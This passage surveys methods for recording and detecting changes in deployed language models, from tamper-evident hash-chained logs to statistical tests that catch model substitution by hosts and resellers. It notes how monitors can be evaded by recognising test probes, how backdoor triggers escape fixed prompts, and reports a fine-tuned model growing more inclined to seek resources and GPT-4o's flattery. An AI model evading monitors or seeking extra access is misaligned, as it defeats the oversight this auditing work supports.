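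Later methods don't need correct answers to compare against. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests automated methods for describing how answers differ between two versions of a model, including one method based on a language model. In two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found differences that Google had not documented. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

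Usama and Qadir ask developers to commit themselves in advance. Before training, the developer describes the region of inputs, *E*, that the update should affect and publishes a hash of the description. Afterwards, a tester measures the "leakage", the share of decisions that changed outside that region:

$$\lambda(E) = P(\text{old and new versions decide differently} \mid x \notin E).$$

Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions. When models were fine-tuned for a particular subject or policy, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the region the update was declared to affect. One medical update raised accuracy outside its region by 1.1 points but changed 9.9% of the decisions there, so a tester measuring only accuracy would have concluded that little had happened. Training the new version to copy the old one's decisions outside the region reduced unintended changes enough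 for many updates to meet a 5% limit. A tester could confirm this with a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled requests. No update met the limit on open-ended chat, where changing the batches alone alters more than 5% of answers.

### Documents that change with the system

A record should explain what the developer was trying to achieve, which a list of changes does not show. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that a team keeps revising for as long as the system runs. Its six sections cover basic details, what the system optimises and why, the people it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. The maintenance section states how often the team will revisit the report and which events will trigger an earlier review. It also contains a changelog of updates, the reasons for them and the lessons learned.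 Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between reward reports and other machine learning documentation, such as model cards, which summarise a model at one point in time.

The template has staff list the measures rewarded in training separately from those they only monitor, and describe how the system might earn its reward in unwanted ways. Both entries would have been relevant to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward and had no release test for flattery. Writing them might have drawn attention to the missing test, but a team can also fill in such a form without thinking of the failure that later occurs.

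Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 with help from its designers. The report raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make the designers take it offline. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), suggested making the reports part of the conformity assessments that state agencies conduct.

Abraham and Bucknall have since proposed more specific triggers. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and drift beyond a threshold on a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt would require disclosure within a fixed period. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they warn that providers might keep behaviour steady on the fixed prompts while it drifts elsewhere. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the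 System* (2026) cites another proposal, for audit trails that cover a language model's whole lifecycle and record both technical events and governance decisions.

### Making the log tamper-evident

An employee who slips an unapproved sentence into a prompt may also be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable:

1. The logging software writes the first entry and computes its hash.
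2. It includes that hash in the second entry, and continues in the same way. If *e<sub>n</sub>* is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash formula, then *h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*e<sub>n</sub>*, *h<sub>n−1</sub>*).
3. At fixed intervals, the operator sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party, such as an auditor, who stores them with the date.
4. To check the log, the auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the result with the stored one.

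Suppose the supplier's result is entry 412, and someone changes 264 handovers to 284 after the hash of entry 500 has been lodged with the auditor. The hash of entry 412 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 413. They can repair this by recomputing the hashes from 412 to 500, which takes less than a second, but the repaired chain then ends in a different hash from the one the auditor holds.

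A hash chain offers much weaker protection without the outside party. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, acknowledges that its own chain can expose accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by the administrator. The number of entries matters because a 500-entry log that loses its last 20 entries is still a valid chain.

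The technique is much older than chatbots. *AUDITA* (2026) traces it to systems such as PeerReview, in which computers on a network keep signed logs and audit one another, and mentions a draft internet standard for hash-chained records of AI agents. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), an organisation can use the technique without a blockchain by keeping its own signed log and periodically lodging a hash with a transparency service.

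The chain proves only existence and integrity, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026): the entry existed by the date of lodging and has not changed since. It does not prove that the entry was true or that its author had permission to make the change. If Okafor typed Brandt's name without asking, the log would preserve a false approval. The chain also does not prove that the log is complete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Entries written since the last lodging can still be rewritten, so an operator who lodges a hash once a day leaves up to a day of entries unprotected.

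Other controls can narrow these gaps. Approvers can sign entries with their own digital keys, and the software that releases new prompts can block each release until it has written an entry. An outside tester can catch some false measurements by sending reference prompts independently.

### What providers publish

Major providers publish a lot, but rarely enough to connect a change in behaviour with its cause. The counts below come from Abraham and Bucknall's 2026 assessment of nine providers, in which one author did the scoring and the other audited the evidence.

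| Type of record | What providers publish | What an outsider would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions | All nine offer versioned names | Proof that the named version produced the answer |
| Release notes | Eight of nine; three or four describe changes to existing versions | The exact change, its time and reason, and measurements before and after |
| System prompts | Anthropic publishes a core prompt for its apps | Every variant, with the times when it was in use |
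| Retirement notices | Usually a date and a replacement | Access to the old version, or an archive of its answers |
| Safety reports | Seven of nine give figures; only Anthropic, in part, names the exact version tested | A link from each figure to a version that outsiders can test |

The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes to existing versions. Seven of the providers also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

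OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* omit details that a record of behaviour should contain. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI announced a new system prompt that would make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational", but did not give the text or any measurements. On 10 January it had shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two settings, and by mistake at a third. The notes have no entry for that day. OpenAI disclosed the change on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake, so for 25 days a customer who noticed worse answers could not have found the reason in the notes. An earlier entry is more useful because it explains why OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week in June 2025. Automated monitoring had detected more content flags, although OpenAI did not say how many more.

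Anthropic's notices can be just as brief. Its *Release notes* for 1 September 2026 introduce two models as the world's most advanced for coding and knowledge work and link to a blog post. The company is more open about prompts, and its archive of them goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, turned the archive into a version history that lets readers compare successive prompts. But the history is incomplete because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off.

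Retirement dates depend on where a customer bought the model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, and said the retirements did not affect its API. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. A researcher could still have collected a baseline from Amazon during those 143 days, though Amazon's serving software might have behaved differently from Anthropic's.

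Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can note the hash and return to the same version later, although a remote user still has to trust Replicate to run that version. Users of open-weight models can download the files and check the version themselves. The public history of such a model can also include changes to the software around it. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) cites an update to the routine that runs a compressed version of the Chinese model ChatGLM2.

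### Privacy and storage

Answers to reference prompts take up little space. The 1,200 answers in the invented example would fill less than a megabyte. Storing every conversation takes far more, since a service with a million conversations a day, at 10 kilobytes each, would accumulate about 3.7 terabytes a year. Each saved version of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up another 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) describes a storage system for families of related models, which can share structure and even parameter values.

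Privacy is the harder problem because live conversations contain names, illnesses and debts, but also reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. When Anthropic's engineers were investigating faults in August 2025, the company's privacy rules protected users but slowed the investigation.

Companies can keep a random sample of conversations. If a fault affects 0.8% of a million requests, a 1% sample would include about 80 of the 8,000 affected, which is enough to investigate. But the sample would have an 82% chance of missing every request from an abuser who sent only 20. Redaction removes names and account numbers, but a name could be the trigger for a backdoor. Deleting conversations after two weeks would have destroyed the early evidence of Anthropic's routing fault, which lasted 30 days before a fix began. Daily counts of refusals and errors, broken down by version and server,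 contain much less personal information, so companies can keep them for longer.

An operator can delete a conversation even if nobody can alter the log, provided it stores the text elsewhere and puts only the text's hash in the chain. The hash should also cover a random number that the operator deletes with the text, since otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead encrypts the contents and lets the operator disclose one event at a time. Employees have privacy interests too. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signatures can expose the people who sign to coercion, and therefore allows pseudonyms.

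Synthetic reference prompts avoid most of these problems. Testers invent them, so they need not contain personal data, and a company can keep the answers indefinitely and show them to an auditor. However, they cover only what the testers thought of, and a provider that knows the prompts can tune its system to them. A sensible compromise is to keep the complete results of reference tests permanently and a small, redacted sample of live traffic for a few months.

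## Detecting that the model behind a service has changed

Someone who has kept an endpoint's old answers can compare their text with that of new answers to test whether it still serves the same model, even without knowing what kind of change to look for. Comparing benchmark scores can miss a change because two different models can score alike. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on a set of difficult science questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that anyone can download, scored 42.9%. A customer who paid for the first and received the second would have trouble noticing from those scores, but a test that compares the text can tell the two models apart because they write different answers.

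### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a reference and to the service, then estimates how much the two distributions of answers differ. The reference can be the tester's own copy of an open model, to check whether a hosting company has altered the model, or the same service at an earlier date, to check whether the service has drifted.

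Counting identical answers would not work. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so even an unchanged model seldom writes the same 50 tokens twice when it samples at temperature 1. Gao and colleagues use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only a measure *k* of how alike two answers to the same prompt are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

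Here *P* is the distribution of the reference's answers and *Q* is the distribution of the service's answers. Each of the first two terms is the average similarity between two answers from the same source, and the last term is twice the average similarity between one answer from each source. If *P* and *Q* are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

The measure that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 24% of positions on average, two service answers agree at 28%, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 18%. The MMD is then 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.16. Because samples vary, the estimated MMD is seldom zero even when the model has not changed. To see how large it gets by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples from the reference model and computed the MMD between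 them.

The researchers first tried the test on open models that they had altered by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median detection rate was 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit original. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning for one purpose evidently changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects, which helps a tester who does not know what has changed.

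In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the researchers ran the weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. The test had a 1% false alarm rate, so fewer than one of these failures would be expected by chance. Every Perplexity endpoint failed the test. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its answers were less varied. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

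A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI passed every test, although it disclosed that it uses quantisation, an optimisation that alters the answers. Only one other company disclosed an optimisation of this kind. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

A tester who has a copy of the model's weights can also use it to score each token the service produces, as in a rank-based test that *DiFR* (2025) describes. Customers of closed models can't use this method because they don't have the weights.

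### Tracking log probabilities

An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when it runs every hour. To reduce the cost, Chauvin and colleagues send only the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

These log probabilities contain much more information than the token itself. Suppose an update raises the probability of some token from 60% to 61%. A tester who sees only which token came out would need about 37,000 replies from before the update and another 37,000 from after it to detect the difference reliably. If the tester can also see the log probability, which rises from −0.511 to −0.494, a few replies are enough as long as the usual fluctuations are smaller than that change. Log probabilities always fluctuate somewhat, so checking whether they are identical would raise constant false alarms.

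The method therefore compares averages:

1. The tester sends "x" *N* times in each of two periods.
2. A service returns only its top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. The tester fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that reply.
3. For each token *i*, the tester averages the log probabilities in each period, giving *ā<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(1)</sup> and *ā<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(2)</sup>.
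4. The distance *S* is the average absolute difference over all *n* tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

For example, if three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 in the first period and −0.45, −1.45 and −3.10 in the second, the differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20, and *S* is 0.13.

A permutation test shows whether a distance of 0.13 is larger than chance would be likely to produce. If nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which period each reply came from, so the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes *S*. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least 0.13. If that happens in three shuffles, the p-value is 0.003, and a change is a much better explanation than chance. The test does not require the fluctuations to follow a particular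 distribution, but it does need enough replies. With three replies from each period, there are only 20 ways to split them, and swapping the two groups leaves *S* the same, so the p-value can never fall below 0.1. With ten from each period, there are 184,756 ways to split them.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare this method with others on small changes. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 conversations, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models of up to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 versions.

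| Method | AUC on TinyChange (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the algebra questions may be nearly as accurate. The difference in cost at GPT-4.1's prices is clear. The figures assume one reply to each prompt per hour, so a tester who compares two sets of ten replies needs several hours to notice a change.

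Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its own paper, mainly because many of these changes were tiny. It reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were removed, whereas log probability tracking reached it with one weight in 1,024 removed. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In one small model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

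The same group used a far stricter threshold when they monitored 189 commercial endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. Each hour they compared the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. They didn't report subtler changes, so 37 is probably an undercount. On the other hand, two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

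Fireworks had the highest rate of changes, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, and OpenAI had none in nearly seven endpoint-years. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. The test may well have been right every time, but without confirmation, the field study cannot establish its false alarm rate.

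### Inputs on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that achieves similar sensitivity from the tokens alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the top score.

At a very low temperature, such a tie is like a coin standing on its edge. If the leading token's score exceeds the runner-up's by *g*, and no other token comes close, the software picks the leader with probability

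$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

When *g* is zero, the model picks each token half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small update raises one token's score by 0.01. At *T* = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice the change. At *T* = 0.001, the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a tester would need only a handful of replies. On an ordinary prompt, where one token's score is a full point ahead, the same update has no visible effect at *T* = 0.001, because the model picks that token practically every time both before and after the update.

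The paper proves a general version of this. With two leading tokens, if an update moves the gap by a small amount *δ*, the squared ratio of signal to noise in each reply is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=p(1-p)\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2.$$

If there is a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. If there is no tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly as *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>, which is faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the signal vanishes.

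Exact ties are common enough in practice to be useful, even though they should almost never occur between scores that can take any value. The researchers attribute the ties to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and the small variations between identical requests.

The method has two stages. In the first, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these border inputs 50 times and records how often each answer comes up. In the second stage, repeated at intervals, the tester sends each border input three times and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

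Three replies to one prompt are too few to show that a model has changed. With two tied tokens, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so treating this as a sign of change would cause a false alarm one time in four. With ten replies, that probability falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. But an update might happen to raise both tied scores equally, and a tester using only that prompt could miss the change. Using several prompts deals with both problems. If a tester sends each of five prompts three times, an unchanged model gives unanimous answers to all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. In the researchers' own trials, five prompts with ten replies each worked better than one prompt with 50.

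For each prompt, the tester measures how far the share of each answer has moved from the recorded split, then averages these distances over the five prompts. If the recorded split was 50–50, the distance is 0.5 when all three new answers agree and 0.17 when they split two to one. Because of the averaging, an occasional unanimous result has little effect.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring for $2.20 a year. At that price, the best text-only rival, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

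The researchers then searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long, which rules out most chance fluctuations. Eight endpoints met this condition.

Together AI's public change log confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Two more changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced on its own service on 23 January. Those companies may have made the same replacement, but the log does not show that they did.

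Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is equivalent to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The two studies used different thresholds and endpoints, and B3IT's sample included only cheap endpoints on which the researchers had found border inputs. The higher rate therefore does not mean that providers had started changing their models more often.

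### Fingerprints and repeated testing

Border inputs differ from model to model, so after every change the tester may have to search for new ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The collection of vectors is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system computes for each prompt the energy distance, a close relative of the MMD:

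$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

*X* and *X*′ are vectors from the first fingerprint, and *Y* and *Y*′ from the second. The system adds the distances over all prompts and uses a permutation test to compute a p-value.

Such frequent testing would normally raise many false alarms. Stability Monitor limits them by combining evidence from successive tests using e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. If nothing has changed and the scores are suitably constructed, their running product has at most a 5% chance of passing 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Weak evidence of a change triggers an alarm only after it has built up over several tests. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

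Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they ran themselves. They changed the model family, version, serving software, number format and temperature, one at a time. The system detected each change at the next fingerprint, except for a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 hourly fingerprints to detect. It raised only one alarm for each change. The results are encouraging, but there were few trials, and most of the researchers work for Project VAIL, which runs the system.

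In a November 2025 comparison of companies hosting Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout, but nearly every new fingerprint at DeepInfra set off an alarm. Learning that an endpoint like DeepInfra's has changed since yesterday is of little use to a customer, because it almost always has. Comparing the hosts with one another is more informative, because it shows which one differs most from the rest.

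### Auditing resellers

The same tests can show whether a reseller delivers the model it advertises. Resellers, or relays, pass customers' requests on to models that other companies run, often at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell. A relay can read and rewrite everything that goes through it, and it can profit by charging for an expensive model and forwarding requests to a cheap one.

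Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. On medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%, while the model that each of the three resellers sold under that name scored about 37%. The researchers also used a program called LLMmap, which sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two resellers' "GPT-5", for example, most resembled a small open model from the GLM family.

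Some of these mismatches are probably not fraud. At four of the 11 endpoints, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 where the reseller had promised GPT-5-mini, and a reseller gains nothing by supplying a more expensive model. The program can also only choose from the models it knows. In a trial on endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. That miss rate is surprisingly high for complete replacements, because Gao and colleagues had detected nearly every swap between unrelated models.

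*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler questions, which ask a model to choose at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the tallies with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the official service. The test clearly distinguished the advertised model from a different one in almost all of the 240 pairings. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced.

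The tallies can also reveal a relay that substitutes only some of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this practice "dilution". If a relay sends a share *π* of requests to a substitute, the probability of each answer is

$$\theta_{\text{relay}}=(1-\pi)\,\theta_{\text{official}}+\pi\,\theta_{\text{substitute}}.$$

Suppose the official model picks 7 in 60% of its replies, the substitute in 20%, and the relay in 50%. Then *π* is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 25%. Miao and colleagues fit this equation to all the answers at once and try every candidate substitute. In simulations with an even mixture of the two models, their estimate was typically off by six percentage points with 50 replies per question and by three points with 200. The method assumes that the substitute is among the candidates and that the relay handles test questions the same way as other requests.

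Changing the system prompt can set off the same alarm as changing the model. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added an instruction about style or format, the test flagged DeepSeek's Flash model at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust to minor changes, but some still set off the alarm in up to 31% of audits. A relay that adds a harmless sentence to the prompt could therefore be flagged as if it had substituted a different model.

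*KBF* (2026) proposes a test that depends less on wording. The test uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which a cheaper model tends to get wrong. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built on this idea to audit 20 relays that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually did not. They sent each question five times to the relay and to the official service, so that a change in the official model would not count against the relay.

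Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but not established. One cheap relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered them all correctly.

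When the researchers repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. One cheap relay's GPT-6 Astra had been 24 points worse than the official version and was now three points worse. At another relay, which charged the full price, the same model went from slightly better than the official version to 25 points worse. The relays may have changed what they served, but the researchers did not audit the official service against itself in the same way, so they do not know how many flags come and go by chance. Either way, a single audit is not enough for a customer to rely on.

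Substitution was particularly hard to detect when only some answers came from a closely related model. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, and the test detected the change only 4% of the time. When they replaced half of the answers, the test detected it 78% of the time.

Bills can also provide clues. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain the difference.

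### Harmless alarms and missed changes

An alarm from any of these tests means the distribution of answers has changed, but the change may be harmless or even an improvement. The distance between the distributions is only a rough guide to how much the change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on programming tasks, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

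A hardware change alone can set off an alarm. In December 2025 Stability Monitor detected a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open models. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, but the cause was not tampering. A sensible response is to run a slower test on the tasks that matter to the customer and to ask the provider what happened. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log probability tracking as a cheap first check to identify when closer testing is needed.

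The tests can also miss changes that matter. A fixed set of prompts shows little about how the system responds to other inputs, and a one-token reply does not directly show changes in the rest of a long answer. If a provider made its model stop earlier to save money at busy times, the first token could stay the same. A backdoor is harder to detect because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The fine-tuning that installed it may still have shifted the model's other answers enough for a sensitive test to detect the change, but only if the tester recorded the baseline before the tampering.

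Faults that affect few requests are just as easy to miss. In August 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. A tester sending 15 requests a day would have reached one of those servers about once every eight days, and a single odd answer would have been easy to overlook among the normal ones.

Providers can also make monitoring harder, whether or not they intend to. Most endpoints withhold log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. B3IT works without log probabilities but needs to see the start of the output, so it failed on two models served by Amazon, which hid the reasoning that came before the answer.

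A dishonest provider could also recognise the test. A customer who sends the letter "x" every hour or asks for a random colour 50 times is easy to spot. The provider could send that customer's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This may deter a large company, but 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found were run by anonymous individuals. To test such a seller, it is better to use varied prompts that look like ordinary work and send them from an ordinary customer's account. Model Equality Testing suits this approach because it works with any prompts, although it costs far more than sending a single letter.

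## Testing whether a particular behaviour has shifted

An operator usually wants to know whether a model has changed in a particular way, such as becoming ruder, more flattering or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A test for any change at all can show only that the model is different. To test for one behaviour, a tester scores each answer on that behaviour and compares the scores with the baseline. The choice of questions can easily make the results misleading, as the best-known early attempt shows.

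Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June. The general press covered this result, including Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

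The 500 numbers used to test whether GPT-4 could identify primes were all prime, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* A model that always answered "prime" would therefore get full marks, and one that always answered "composite" would get none. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They think GPT-4's habitual guess had changed, and that neither version could tell primes from composites. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly alter by fine-tuning.

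Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 still called nearly every number composite, so its accuracy was close to chance. But the March version did much better than Narayanan and Kapoor had found, probably because their test left out composites with a factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues sampled have such a factor, and more than half are even.

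The revised results still fit a change in behaviour better than a loss of ability. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in March but only four in June, usually just the answer. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap measured with the instruction came from the June version ignoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little comfort to users, because a change in behaviour can break a product too.

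### Turning answers into scores

The choice of score can reverse the conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and counted how many answers ran without editing. The share fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, mainly because that version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. A company that feeds the answers straight into other software would care about the first score, while a student learning to program would care about the second. The tester should decide which score matters before seeing the results.

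A scoring function takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. For refusals, the score can be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. For toxicity, many researchers have used Perspective API, a Google service whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. For flattery, a tester can give a second language model (a "judge") a written scale and have it grade each answer. People can also score answers. Chen and colleagues labelled every reply to 100 sensitive questions by hand and found that GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June.

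Hand-labelling is too slow for regular monitoring, so the tester needs to know how far to trust an automatic classifier. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan had one open model classify the replies of two others, and checked a sample of 60 labels against those of human and AI reviewers. The classifier agreed with the reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. When it classified 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. The classifier accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than finding a better classifier.

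Each behaviour needs its own score. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest, which measures whether the model turns down chances to expand its own resources or access, fell by about 18 points. Picking out the largest of seven changes can mislead, because seven independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 30% chance of producing at least one. Kaplan therefore tested again with new questions on self-interest and found a drop of 12 points, which showed that the change was real but that the first estimate had been too high.

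### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic answer to 2% of the reference prompts, and the operator wants to know if an update has raised this to 3%. At a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two error rates. With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.02 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.03, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 answers per version. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take only about 290, because the difference in the denominator is squared. Monitoring a rare behaviour therefore requires many answers, and it helps to choose prompts that provoke the behaviour fairly often.

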